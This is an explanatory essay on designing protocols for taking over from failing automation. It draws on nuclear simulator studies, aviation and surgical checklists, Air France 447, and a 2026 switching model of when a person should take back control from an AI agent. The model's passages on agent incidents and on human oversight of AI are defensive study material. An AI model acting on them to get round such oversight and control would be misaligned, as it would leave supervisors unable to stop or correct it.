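| Airliner in cruise | Disconnect the suspect automation, fly by hand and land at a suitable airport |
| Airliner on approach | Climb away and investigate at a safe height |
| Patient who depends on a ventilator | Ventilate by hand while a colleague fetches another machine |
| Driverless car that has not set off | Stay parked |
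| Driverless car in a live lane | Slow down and pull off at the first safe place |
| Driverless car that cannot steer | Brake, switch on the hazard lights and call for help |

Some of these states are safe only for a while. An aircraft runs low on fuel and a nurse squeezing a bag gets tired, so the protocol needs a second time limit for leaving the state.

Staff also need to know which phase of operation applies. NEI uses different triggers for a plant at full power and one that is refuelling, when crews have opened some systems for maintenance and rely on other instruments. Staff grade an event using the triggers for the phase the plant was in when the event began, even if the phase has since changed. That is sensible for judging severity, but they have to choose actions that suit the present phase. For example, a pilot whose engine trouble began on the runway can't brake once the aircraft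 is in the air.

Gaube and colleagues point out that handing control to a person is safe only if she is aware enough of the situation. Until she confirms that she has control, the system needs to hold a steady course or carry out its own default action.

### A 2026 model of when to take back control

The threshold rule covers a single decision, but someone who oversees an AI agent for hours has to keep deciding whether to take over, check more closely or hand control back. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an optimal switching problem, the mathematical problem of finding the best policy for moving between modes of operation. The two modes are a person directing the work with the AI's help and the AI working alone.

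One approach is to assume that an agent's errors cluster. In one recorded session, a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. This approach describes such errors with a Hawkes process, in which each incident raises the expected rate of further incidents by an amount that fades with time.

They tested the idea on two sets of records from real agents. One set, which they had held back for the test, had 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents, and the other had 9,017 decisions with 270 failures. In both, a model that kept track of earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a model that did not. They call the analysis exploratory because their labels are provisional and they had already tried versions of the model before the larger test.

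The policy comes from a simulation in which a program learned by trial and error to balance the quality of the work against human time, checking, instability and handovers. A penalty for each handover discouraged it from switching back and forth. Starting with the AI in charge, the learned policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. Starting with a person in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never handing over. Without its record of when incidents had occurred, the program scored −97.2 when a person started in charge, which was worse than never handing over.

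The recommendations depend heavily on the assumptions, and a company that misjudged how strongly incidents cluster or the fixed cost of human control could get nearly the opposite advice. When the simulated incidents clustered half as strongly as in the standard case, the person had control 0.9 percent of the time, compared with 46.4 percent in the standard case and 73.6 percent when clustering was 1.5 times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75 to 125 percent of its standard value cut the person's share from 76 percent to 14 percent.

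Yan and colleagues say that using the model in practice would require measurements of how far supervision reduces incidents, reliable observation of the incidents, and tested figures for costs and for how a project develops. They also assume that the supervisor sees each incident promptly. The model does not cover delays like those at Marshall and Macondo, where staff saw the readings but took them for something harmless. Yan and colleagues expect late detection to let incidents build up before a takeover, and they leave this problem for future work.

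The model also cannot give a deadline for a takeover, because its policy sets only the average rate of switching. If that rate is one takeover every ten minutes, there is still a 37 percent chance that nobody has taken over after ten minutes and a 5 percent chance after thirty. Yan and colleagues write that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside the model.

Two other 2026 models for people who share control with a machine produce explicit thresholds. *Flip-Team* (2026) proves that, for one mathematically simple class of systems, the thresholds don't depend on the system's current state, so a designer could calculate them in advance. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the machine hands over when human control has a large enough cost advantage, given how prone the person is to override the machine anyway. Designers have to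 supply the costs in that model too, so they still need data.

A protocol writer can already use the idea that incidents cluster. Suppose that for a day after a real failure, another is three times as likely as usual. One alarm from the records agent then means a 12 percent chance of a real failure instead of 4.3 percent, so the analyst should stop the agent at the first alarm that day. To check the threefold figure, the company would have to log every alarm, the explanation staff gave at the time and the cause they later found. The same log would show how often staff explain away real failures.

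## When the procedure does not fit the situation

Triggers, timers and probability thresholds help only if the protocol contains an instruction for the situation. Sometimes no procedure covers the fault, or the right one exists but the written steps don't lead the operator to it. Two procedures can also conflict, and a discretion clause can leave the choice to an operator who doesn't realise she has a choice.

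In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994), Roth, Mumaw and Lewis observed all of these gaps when they studied crews in the training simulators of two American nuclear plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant handled that plant's variants of two emergencies. Some were regular shift crews, and others were administrative staff with operating licences. The researchers filmed them and looked for actions and remarks that no written step had prompted. They excluded a few runs, for example where several crew members knew the scenario in advance, and analysed the remaining 38.

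| Emergency | Plant | Crews analysed | Gap in the procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak into a low-pressure cooling system | 1 | 11 | A step required crews to find and isolate the leak but didn't explain how |
| The same leak, spreading to another system | 2 | 9 | Most crews could not reach the procedure for such leaks |
| Loss of feedwater, with a leaking relief valve | 1 | 8 | No instructions for the leak, and only a discretion clause on starting a safety system |
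| The same, but crews regain the feedwater | 2 | 10 | Some steps would undo the recovery |

### A leak without instructions

In the first emergency, reactor coolant leaked into a cooling system built for low pressure. Some of it escaped through a relief valve into a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. The radiation there made the accident look like an ordinary pipe break inside the building, so the procedures led crews to the instructions for one.

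All 11 crews at Plant 1 got out the piping diagrams. Eight found a single plausible cause for all the symptoms, two concluded that there were two separate leaks, and one only suspected a problem in the low-pressure system. Ten crews considered closing a valve that would cut off the affected part of that system, and six decided to do so at once. Of the other four, three said that no procedure directed them to close it, although the procedure they were using contained a step to isolate the leak.

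Plant 2 had a procedure for this kind of leak. Crews could reach it only through a check for radiation in a neighbouring building, and the researchers timed the leak so that radiation would appear there after most crews had done the check. Six crews did the check too early, two followed a route that skipped it, and only one met the condition for opening the leak procedure. The rules for using the procedures gave crews no reason to go back. Three of the eight crews that had not met the condition opened the leak procedure anyway, and seven of all nine crews isolated the affected part of the system.

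One crew at Plant 2 went back and forth between two procedures. Because pressure was rising, they had to switch off a pump that fed water into the reactor system. The pressure then fell, so they had to switch it on again. The pump only just made up for the leak, and the cycle could have gone on indefinitely. Their technical adviser saw that they needed to reach the procedure for cooling down the plant, and worked out that if they left the pump off, the pressure would be falling at the next check and they could move on. This meant overriding a written condition, as did the solution an outside expert later preferred.

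### "If conditions degrade"

In the second emergency, the plant lost the feedwater its steam generators need to carry heat away from the reactor. As part of the recovery procedure, crews opened and closed a relief valve. The valve kept leaking, although its indicator showed it as closed.

Early in the same procedure, crews blocked the automatic start of safety injection (SI), which pumps emergency water into the reactor, so that it would not start needlessly during later steps. After that, they had to start it by hand if it was needed. The only guidance on when to do so was a caution that "manual SI actuation may be required if conditions degrade". The choice was difficult because injection would make up for the leak, but it would also hamper the effort to regain feedwater and could force the crew to use a less desirable way of cooling the reactor.

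At Plant 1, conditions clearly degraded. Seven of the eight crews concluded that a steam bubble had formed in the reactor vessel. The vessel's water-level reading fell below 90 percent in at least four cases and reached 76 percent in one. Six crews discussed starting injection. Four decided against it because they could find no procedure directing them to start it, and in a fifth the supervisor said no. According to the study's text, the sixth crew decided to start injection, but the results table lists the decision as a delay on the technical adviser's advice.

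Four of the eight crews had read the caution aloud when they blocked the system, but none mentioned it in these discussions. When instructors raised it afterwards, the crews did not think it had applied. Six of the eight said they had to wait for an explicit criterion, such as a vessel level below 40 percent, which would have led them to another procedure. The exercise ended well before that point, so it is unclear whether they would have waited that long.

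Crews at Plant 2 interpreted the caution differently. Nine of ten read it aloud, two brought it up when they became worried, and some considered injection once the pressurizer level had fallen below 17 percent. Most crews at Plant 1 did not see that the caution gave them a choice. They were used to detailed instructions and assumed that the vague word "degrade" referred to a criterion written down somewhere else.

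### Steps that would undo the recovery

Crews at Plant 2 regained feedwater by an unusual route and then had to return to the procedure they had been using before the loss. One step in that procedure was to close the valves that the new supply was flowing through. All eight crews that worked through the procedure left those valves open. The background documents for the procedures covered such cases and called for "some judgment" from the operator.

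Another step was to start injection if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. It was, but all seven crews that reached the step decided against injection because they thought they had caused the drop by cooling the plant. Five crews were right, but the other two should have started injection because their relief valve was still leaking. One of these two did so later, when its readings met another criterion. In the other crew, everyone except the supervisor knew the scenario and had agreed only to supply him with readings. He had not found the leak by the end of the exercise.

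Most crews performed well. Roth and colleagues estimate that about a tenth struggled to find the fault, because at least one crew in each variant failed to find it. The proportion was higher in the feedwater emergency at Plant 1, where three of the eight crews never identified the leak. The researchers designed the scenarios to require judgement, so their results show how crews handle gaps in procedures but not how often such gaps occur.

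### Strict and flexible crews at Halden

*Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) reviews three later studies from the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway with a full control-room simulator. In one study, 14 Swedish crews followed the procedures fairly closely in emergencies they regularly trained for, but often departed from them when there were extra malfunctions. For example, when the researchers simulated a ruptured steam-generator tube without the usual radiation alarms, nine of the 14 crews went to the right procedure even though the written condition for entering it had not been met.

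The researchers based that scenario on an accident at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in March 1993. The crew twice reached the check for a ruptured tube, and both times the radiation monitors were not in alarm. Their training had discouraged them from repeating the check. Eventually they recognised the rupture and entered a procedure for restoring a safety function, which gave them another chance to diagnose it. An NRC (1993) inspection team found that they had shut the plant down without endangering the public, but its main criticisms were of the emergency procedures and how staff used them. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993) alerted other plants to the weakness.

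Halden tested five American crews, from three plants, because some observers thought the Swedish crews' behaviour merely reflected a liberal national attitude to procedures. American crews have a reputation for strictness. In one scenario, the procedures contained no action to isolate a leak. Massaiu lists 13 things crews did on their own initiative. One crew did 12 of them and another did only one. Three crews from the same plant did 12, 11 and three.

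The American crews that followed the procedures more strictly did worse. In a scenario with a loss of feedwater, the two crews that made the fewest decisions of their own relied on safety injection for 137 and 118 minutes, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the other three, and both cooled the reactor too much. Strict crews were not consistently faster. But the sample was only five crews, and the researchers had designed the scenarios so that following the procedures literally would cause trouble. Massaiu also notes that less proficient crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. Strictness may therefore partly result from a crew's difficulties rather than cause them.

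In the third study, researchers counted every deliberate action that six Swedish crews took without direction from the current procedure step. About 60 percent of these actions had good consequences for the plant. Crews that improvised more did not perform better overall, but better crews' improvisations succeeded more often. The researchers attributed the poor decisions to limited engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how a plant behaves in different accidents. Simulator training usually covers only about the first hour of an accident, when the procedures are most detailed. The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret because Massaiu doesn't report how often the written steps would have worked in the same cases.

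Complications can also cause crews to fail on an American plant's own training simulator. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report that none of three crews failed the task in a simple tube rupture. Three of four crews failed one of the tasks when a tube ruptured after a loss of feedwater, and all four failed when the reactor's coolant pumps lost the water for their seals.

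### Should procedures cover everything?

Some people in the nuclear industry want procedures to cover every contingency. Edward Frederick, an operator at Three Mile Island during the accident, later said that no operator should face a situation that an engineer had not already analysed. On this view, a gap in a procedure is a defect to fix by rewriting it. That sometimes works, and a later version of the guidelines behind Plant 1's procedures did contain the missing route to the leak procedure. But Plant 2 already had such a route, and crews missed it because the radiation appeared too late. To prevent this, the writers would have needed to foresee every fault and every order in which its symptoms might appear.

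Others argue that procedures need only be good enough to prevent severe damage. According to Massaiu, the owners' group that maintains the procedures for most of the world's pressurised-water reactors holds that the operator "responds to the changing states rather than controlling the plant". People who take this view worry more about a wrong improvisation than a slow response. The two crews that wrongly decided against injection are evidence for this view. Roth and colleagues also agree that crews who followed the procedures by rote in their scenarios would eventually have prevented severe core damage. But the plant would have lost much of its safety margin first, and a crew following every step literally would have shut off the feedwater it had just regained.

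Roth and colleagues favour a third position, that trained judgement has to fill the gaps, and Massaiu considers it the most realistic account of what operators do. They point to crews who understood the purpose of a step well enough to notice when it made no sense. In the feedwater emergency, three crews missed an instruction to change procedures, but all three noticed within two steps, when they reached an action that the situation plainly did not call for. But some crews lack the knowledge that such judgement requires. Neither Massaiu nor Roth and colleagues claim to have settled the dispute.

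The evidence supports the view that good crews cope by using trained judgement, but it doesn't show that procedure writers should leave gaps for them to fill. Crews judged well when they knew why a step was wrong, as with the valves they had opened themselves. They had more trouble when a harmless cause and a dangerous one produced the same reading. A written criterion or a default action is most useful in those cases.

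### Replacing discretion with a criterion

The caution at Plant 1 could have been more specific. Here is an invented version, with figures that engineers would have to replace:

> While automatic injection is blocked, the reactor operator reads the vessel level aloud every five minutes. If two readings in a row are below 90 percent, the supervisor starts injection within five minutes. The supervisor may also start it earlier, without waiting for any criterion to be met.

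This version names the people responsible, sets a limit and a deadline, and states outright that the supervisor has a choice.

A criterion can specify an exact number and still not fit the situation. Plant 2's criterion for starting injection was that the crew could not keep the pressurizer level above 4 percent. Five crews saw the level fall below that, though none had a leak at the time. One started injection immediately. Another saw readings of zero and 2 percent and agreed to inject if the level did not recover. About five minutes later it was back at 6 percent. A writer could build that crew's wait into the criterion by requiring the level to stay low for a set time, and could also add a second sign that cooling alone would not produce, such as a rising level in the tank that collects water from the relief valve.

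### A fallback for when nothing fits

Some situations will fall outside even good criteria, so the protocol needs a fallback. Like a symptom-based procedure, the fallback should protect the system's basic functions whatever the cause of the problem, while somebody investigates.

It helps to give those two jobs to different people. In the leak emergency, six crews split up, with some members continuing the procedures while the rest looked for the leak. They reached the procedure for cooling down the plant in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for ten crews that alternated between the two jobs. But people working separately can get in each other's way. In one crew, the group looking for the leak had shut off a cooling loop that the others needed for their next step. The crew sorted this out quickly because both groups were keeping the supervisor informed.

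The company in the invented records agent example also needs a fallback. Suppose its protocol requires the analyst to stop the agent and then restore the damaged records from the backup, but she finds that colleagues have already corrected 300 of them by hand. Restoring those records would erase the corrections. No instruction covers this case, but a general one would be enough: "If no step fits, keep the agent's editing access off, copy the database as it stands, and call the database engineer." This may add a few hours, but it preserves the corrections. The instruction belongs on the first page, with no entry condition, so that nobody misses it the way the crews at Plant 2 missed the leak procedure.

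### When people may depart from the text

American nuclear plants have a formal rule for departing from their licences in an emergency. Chilk (1982), in *Staff Requirements*, records that the NRC's commissioners voted 5–0 in July 1982 to publish the proposed rule. The version now on the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, allows a plant to take reasonable action outside its licence conditions when the public needs protection immediately and no permitted action that would protect it adequately is immediately apparent.

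Under the rule described in the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a licensed senior operator or someone of higher rank must approve such a departure. The plant doesn't need the agency's permission first. But if the plant's only problem is that compliance would force a needless shutdown, it has to ask the agency for an exemption from enforcement, according to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*.

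The shift lead at Marshall who turned to an unapproved draft would have failed this test, because the approved procedure already called for a shutdown that would have protected the public. A rule for departing from procedure should let people add protection the procedure lacks, but not let them skip a protective step because it is inconvenient.

The rule concerns licence conditions, so an organisation still needs its own rule for individual steps in a procedure. The crews in the 1994 study offer a good model. Before they skipped a step, supervisors generally asked the rest of the crew for their views and got approval from the shift supervisor. When crews at Plant 1 were deciding whether to close the valve on the low-pressure system, they considered four questions that would suit most protocols:

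- Do we need this system now, or might we need it soon?
- Can we reverse the action?
- Is there another way to do what the system does?
- Does another procedure give instructions for this action?

For the records agent, the analyst needs a second person's approval to skip a protective step. If nobody is available, she uses the fallback.

Anyone who departs from the procedure should record the step, the reason, who approved it, and what they expect to happen by when. The two crews that wrongly decided against injection believed their own cooling had lowered the pressure. If they had written down when they expected the pressure to recover, they would have had a fixed time to reconsider. The analyst's entry might read: "14:20. Skipped step 6 (restoring from backup) because staff have corrected 300 records by hand. Approved by the database engineer. By 16:00 we expect a sample of 50 to match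 the original forms. If it doesn't, we will check all 300."

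## Writing and maintaining the document

The company with the records agent has settled its triggers, default action and fallback, and now has to put them into a document that an analyst can follow at 3 a.m. Airlines have long written such documents. In *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, Barshi, Mauro and colleagues (2016) drew on what they learned from airlines, manufacturers and accident reports to develop a seven-step process for NASA.

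### NASA's seven steps

1. Decide whether a procedure needs writing or changing. The usual reasons are new equipment, new people, a new kind of operation or a known problem.
2. Set up the work. The writers need people who know the technology, human limitations and daily operations, and they need managers who can settle conflicts of policy.
3. Find out what is causing the problem, using incident reports, recorded data and an analysis of the task.
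4. Design the procedure and test it.
5. Write it.
6. Introduce it, with training and an explanation of the change.
7. Monitor how people use it.

Writing comes fifth because good wording can't fix a procedure that addresses the wrong problem. Barshi and colleagues describe one crew that forgot to set the flaps and had to abandon its take-off, and another that followed the wrong taxiway onto a runway. Both crews had been working through their "before takeoff" procedure while taxiing, so moving that procedure to another time would deal with both errors. The quick remedies would be an extra checklist line for the flaps and a rule that the co-pilot calls out each taxiway, but crews would still be doing the procedure while taxiing.

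Designers should also ask whether they need a procedure at all, since people start to ignore procedures when there are too many. A procedure should state its purpose, when to use it, who does each step and how, and how to confirm the result. That is enough for starting an engine, but a failure-response protocol also needs a deadline, a default action and conditions for restart.

Procedures should follow from an organisation's policies, and policies from its general philosophy of operation, a scheme associated with *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (Degani and Wiener, 1994). When no step in a procedure fits the situation, an analyst who knows that company policy is to stop the agent when in doubt still has some guidance.

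The designers first test a procedure themselves, by talking it through and then in a simulator. Ordinary pilots then try it with only the training that everyone else will get. If the designers succeed and the ordinary pilots fail, the designers may be relying on techniques they never wrote down.

### The 84 percent fall in errors

Barshi and colleagues report that in one carefully evaluated case, procedures developed this way cut airline pilots' observed errors by 84 percent. Their summary doesn't name the airline or give the baseline. Mauro's institute, Decision Research, describes what is probably the same project in *Human Oriented Procedure Design*, but gives the reduction as about 80 percent and identifies the airline only as "a major US airline".

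In that project, trained observers sat behind the crew on normal flights and logged what the pilots did under the old procedures. The airline then taught some of the same pilots the new procedures, and observers watched them on flights with passengers. Errors dropped immediately. The airline adopted the procedures, and further checks followed four and eight months later. The institute found similar results for routine and safety-critical items.

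This is better evidence than most procedure writers have, because it comes from real flights and covers several months. But Decision Research mentions no comparison group that kept the old procedures, and the observers probably knew which procedures each crew was using. The redesign also moved many tasks from approach and landing to the quieter cruise phase and dropped others, so some of the fall in mistakes may reflect having fewer steps to get wrong. The project dealt with normal operations, and it can't show what better wording alone would achieve in an emergency.

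### Rules for the wording

Suppose a manager at the company replaces "monitor the agent and intervene if necessary" with this:

> The agent should be paused and the deputy informed as required if there are too many date changes and/or complaints, unless these can be explained (see Backup Manual, section 4). WARNING: Confirm that edits have stopped before restoring records.

It looks more like a procedure than the old rule did, but it breaks most of the rules that Barshi and colleagues recommend:

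| Rule | Reason | Fault in the manager's draft |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step | Someone interrupted halfway through a step may later assume it is finished | "Paused and the deputy informed" |
| Condition before action | People may act before they have read the condition | "If" comes after the action |
| Explicit AND and OR | Readers must know whether one sign is enough | "And/or" |
| Numbers with units | Two people will understand "too many" differently, and a bare "10" could mean edits a minute or a percentage | "Too many date changes" |
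| Few cross-references | Readers may not come back, or may land on an outdated page | "See Backup Manual" |
| Place-keeping, such as numbered steps and a marked end | After a phone call, it is easier to remember "step 4" than a place in a paragraph | No numbers |
| No actions in warnings | People read warnings as background and may miss the action | "Confirm that edits have stopped" |

Joining signs with AND or OR affects how many failures a trigger catches, as the earlier two-sign example showed. Mixing AND and OR in one line is even riskier, because "a date alarm AND a complaint OR a rejected edit" can be read two ways. Putting each alternative on its own line under the heading "any one of these" avoids the problem.

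In the 1994 simulator study, the caution about safety injection broke the last rule in the table. The crews at Plant 1 who had read the caution aloud never mentioned it after conditions got worse.

The manager's draft also doesn't say who must pause the agent, an easy omission with a passive phrase like "should be paused". Barshi and colleagues want steps written as commands, phrased positively where possible, because a reader who misses the word "not" will do the opposite of what the writer meant. They also object to "as required" and "set" as checklist responses. A pilot who answers "position fifteen, indicated fifteen" has confirmed the positions of both the flap lever and the flaps. Similarly, the analyst can record two readings of the edit count instead of writing "stopped".

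### The records agent protocol

Here is the company's protocol, rewritten to follow those rules. Like the rest of the example, it is invented.

> **RECORDS AGENT: STOPPING BAD EDITS**
> Version 1, approved 1 June. Replaces all earlier versions and drafts.
>
> **Decision owner:** the analyst on call. IF the analyst has not acknowledged an alarm within 5 minutes, the deputy takes over. Anyone may turn off the agent's editing access at any time, without approval.
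>
> **IF any one of these occurs, go to step 5:**
> - 13 or more of the last 200 merges joined records with different dates of birth.
> - The database rejected more than 5 percent of edits in each of 3 consecutive minutes.
> - The automatic check has produced no result for 15 minutes.
> - A date alarm occurs within 24 hours of a confirmed failure.
> - A customer reports a wrong date during a date alarm.
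>
> **For any other date alarm, start at step 1.** The 15-minute timer runs from the time shown on the alarm.
>
> 1. Slow the agent to 10 edits a minute.
> 2. Compare 30 changed dates with the original forms, using dates on which the day is 12 or lower.
> 3. IF any date is wrong, THEN go to step 5.
> 4. IF all 30 are right AND the deputy agrees after seeing the forms, THEN log the explanation to cancel the timer. END.
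> 5. Turn off the agent's editing access.
> 6. Read the count of edited records twice, 2 minutes apart.
> 7. IF the count has risen, THEN call the database engineer to disconnect the agent.
> 8. Tell the manager.
>
> **Default action:** WHEN the timer reaches 15 minutes, the software turns off editing access. Between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., it does so at the first alarm of any kind. In both cases, go to step 6.
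>
> **Restart** only WHEN all of these are true, even after a false alarm:
> - Staff have explained the alarm.
> - Staff have reversed any bad edits.
> - The agent has passed a test on a copy of the database.
> - A second person has seen the evidence and agrees.
>
> Run the agent at 10 edits a minute for the first hour.
>
> **IF no step fits:**
> - Keep editing access off.
> - Copy the database as it stands.
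> - Call the database engineer.
>
> END

The timer is 15 minutes because the earlier calculation showed that an alarm still unexplained by then justifies a stop. It starts at the time on the alarm so that an analyst who reads the message late doesn't gain extra minutes. If the date check runs every ten minutes and catches a failure the first time, the agent makes at most 400 bad edits before the alarm. If nobody answers, it makes another 600 before the software stops it. The total is at most 1,000 bad edits, half of what the backup can restore.

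Step 2 requires 30 comparisons because a smaller sample could easily miss a partial failure. If the agent had swapped the day and month in one of every ten dates, 30 random comparisons would miss all the swaps about 4 percent of the time, and ten would miss them 35 percent of the time. At 20 seconds each, 30 comparisons take ten minutes. That leaves only five minutes for answering the alarm and consulting the deputy, so the company may need to have the software bring up the forms.

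### What to memorise and what to read

Barshi and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a list. With a do-list, people read an item, do it, and go on to the next. With a check-list in the strict sense, they have already done the work from memory and use the list to confirm it. Pilots repeat normal procedures so often that memory is usually good enough, and the check-list needs only a few items. Some items are included because missing them would be dangerous, and others because checking them confirms a whole group of actions. For example, normal engine readings show that the crew started the engine correctly.

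Emergencies are different, because most pilots meet them only in training. Barshi and colleagues recommend a do-list for these, with no memorised steps. Elsewhere they are less strict and accept memorised steps if the writer can't avoid them and marks them clearly. A reasonable test is whether the harm would get much worse while someone found the page. A team treating a cardiac arrest has to start chest compressions before anyone picks up a checklist. The records agent makes only 40 edits in the minute it might take to open the protocol, so the analyst doesn't need to memorise any steps. The alarm message can link to the protocol.

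Unlike a laminated card, an electronic checklist can show which items are still undone. Some connect to the aircraft's systems and appear automatically when the crew needs them. In *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (2001), Boorman, a Boeing engineer, used two decades of airline accidents to assess how many of them such checklists might prevent. He argued that they reduce or eliminate several kinds of error, including skipped lines. Boeing sells aircraft with electronic checklists, so it had an interest in the answer, but showing crews which items remain is clearly useful.

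An automatic check can also catch what people miss. In an example from *Deviation from procedures and checklists* (2025), by Switzerland's civil aviation office (BAZL), pilots forget to set the flaps after a call from the cabin crew. An alarm sounds when they run the electronic configuration check, and they correct the setting. But Barshi and colleagues point out that take-off warning systems have failed before accidents, and that checking whether the flaps are extended won't detect a wrong angle.

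Holding a paper checklist reminds a pilot that it is unfinished, and an airline can change it without asking the manufacturer. Paper also works when the computers don't, so the company should keep a copy of its protocol somewhere that doesn't depend on the database the agent is editing.

### A trial of checklists in surgical crises

A randomised trial in medicine measured more directly what a written aid can do in an emergency. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader, Boorman and colleagues (2013) recruited 17 operating-room teams from a teaching hospital and two community hospitals. The teams worked through 106 simulated crises, including cardiac arrest, severe allergic reactions and heavy bleeding. Such events are common across a large hospital, but any one doctor or nurse may rarely see them.

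Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its scenarios with a set of crisis checklists and the other half from memory. Teams missed 23 percent of the critical steps from memory and 6 percent with the checklists. AHRQ (2013), the US health agency that funded the work, called this a reduction of nearly 75 percent. Because every team worked both ways, the difference can't be due to better teams getting the checklists.

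The result is strong evidence that a list helps people remember steps they already know how to carry out. It is weaker evidence about patient outcomes, because the researchers measured the care teams gave to simulated patients. The teams also knew they were in a simulation and had good reason to expect a crisis. In a real operation, staff first have to recognise the crisis, and they may never reach for the checklist (see the next section).

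Observations of real work are less encouraging. Berman and Dismukes (2010) reported 899 departures from correct practice on 60 airline flights. Of these, 194 involved checklists, about three a flight. Total departures per flight ranged from one to 38. The checklists were mostly everyday ones that pilots had run through hundreds of times, so the figures don't contradict the surgical trial, but they do suggest that people may not keep using a list as they did in a trial once it becomes routine.

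### Keeping the document up to date

The shift lead at Marshall knew he was following a draft, so marking drafts clearly is not enough. A better precaution is to keep them out of the control room. The company with the records agent could send drafts only to reviewers, with a closing date for comments, and delete the copies once it has approved or rejected the text.

The approved version also needs to be the only one that staff can find. Its version number and date should be at the top, and the link in the alarm message should open the current text. Someone has to keep a list of the printed copies and replace them all on the same day. A change to one document can also break a step in another that refers to it. If the Backup Manual gained a new section 2, for instance, the manager's reference to section 4 would point to the wrong section.

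Departments should agree on what the important words mean. Barshi and colleagues cite a fatal misunderstanding in which "descend, two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet, was taken as "descend to four zero zero", meaning 400. Enbridge's control room and its analysts had no shared terms for an alarm. Analysts, engineers and customer service could agree that, for the records agent, "stopped" means the edit count has stayed the same for two minutes and "explained" means two people have seen the evidence. They also need a word such as "unresolved" for an alarm that nobody can classify yet.

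When the text changes, staff should learn why. Pilots complain about "training by bulletin", in which they receive a notice to do something differently but no reason for the change. Barshi and colleagues suggest recording the alternatives the designers rejected, because pilots are likely to propose them later. That material belongs in a training document, where it won't clutter the steps.

The company should review the protocol after every use, including stops that proved unnecessary. Reviewers can compare the log with the protocol to see which steps people skipped, where they hesitated, and whether 15 minutes was enough. They should also occasionally review the whole set of procedures. Decision Research warns that procedures tend to grow by small additions, each sensible at the time, until the result is unwieldy or even dangerous. The users change too. Barshi (2021), in *Insight*, noted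 a rise in checklist errors in pilots' reports to NASA, although voluntary reports can't show how much the error rate rose.

After someone omits a step, managers often want to add a line or repeat an existing one. Barshi and colleagues doubt that repetition helps, because someone who believes a step is done will probably still believe it at the second reminder. They prefer a different check with the same purpose.

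In the earlier example, colleagues had corrected 300 records by hand before the analyst could restore them from the backup. The company could add a step for her to check for such corrections. But if the review found that her colleagues hadn't known a restoration was coming, it would be better to lock the affected records as soon as the agent stops. An analyst who didn't help write the change should then test it on a copy of the database before anyone approves version 2.

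## Why people with a sound protocol still act late

Air France had a written procedure for pilots who lost their airspeed readings, and all three pilots of Flight 447 had done a simulator exercise on it. When the readings failed over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, neither pilot at the controls called for the procedure. The Airbus A330 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

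### Air France 447: a procedure nobody called for

France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected with a warning. The copilot who was flying took manual control and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds".

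The pilots noticed the fault at once and named it correctly. The procedure covered the nose angle and engine thrust, which a crew can set without knowing the airspeed. But the second copilot began reading out fault messages in no clear order, and none of them was a warning that the airspeed readings disagreed. He asked his colleague several times to descend, then started calling the captain.

After 46 seconds the stall warning began sounding continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The flying pilot selected take-off thrust and raised the nose. The warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. All three airspeed displays were working again about a minute after the fault began, but by then the aircraft had stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall.

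BEA concluded that the aviation industry's safety model relied too much on crews to keep control of the aircraft and then diagnose the fault quickly enough to find the right entry in a "dictionary of procedures". A crew too confused to keep control could not diagnose the fault either.

### Noticing: the check that always comes out right

An alarm alerted the copilots that something was wrong. A fault that sets off no alarm goes unnoticed unless someone is watching for it, and people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. Lee and Seppelt write that the crew of the Royal Majesty disregarded boats in the area, lights on the shore and even a change in the colour of the water.

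The best figures on everyday monitoring come from the 60 airline flights mentioned earlier. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crews and noted every deviation from written procedure, however minor. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) classed 391 of the 899 deviations as monitoring failures. Pilots left out 113 required checks, and crews caught only one of those omissions. Pilots also missed the call "1,000 feet to go", which prepares them to level off, about a third of the time. Often they made it only after an automatic chime had reminded them. The chime is very reliable, but the call is meant to protect the crew when somebody has set the automation wrongly and no chime comes.

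Dismukes and Berman suggest two main causes, which they describe as plausible but somewhat speculative. One is that monitoring competes with other work, such as talking on the radio. The other is expectation. A pilot who has seen a switch in the right position thousands of times may look straight at it in the wrong position and not notice. Pilots also get no feedback on how well they monitor, whereas the aircraft responds immediately if they handle the controls badly. The counts are approximate because the study had only one observer, who used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking.

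People who supervise AI have similar trouble. Gaube and colleagues cite research from 2021 to 2025 in which overseers missed wrong outputs or failed to intervene effectively, and some studies in which overseers added their own errors and biases. They also write that nobody yet understands when human oversight of AI works. Aviation has dealt with the problem for longer, but a pilot's instruments are easier to interpret than the output of an opaque system whose performance can change over time.

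One countermeasure is to have software keep watch and alert a person, as the invented records agent's automatic check does. However, Lee and Seppelt describe how operators given a new safety device may reduce their own effort, so that safety stays the same or even gets worse. They cite anti-lock brakes, which have not improved driving safety as much as engineers expected, partly because drivers changed their behaviour.

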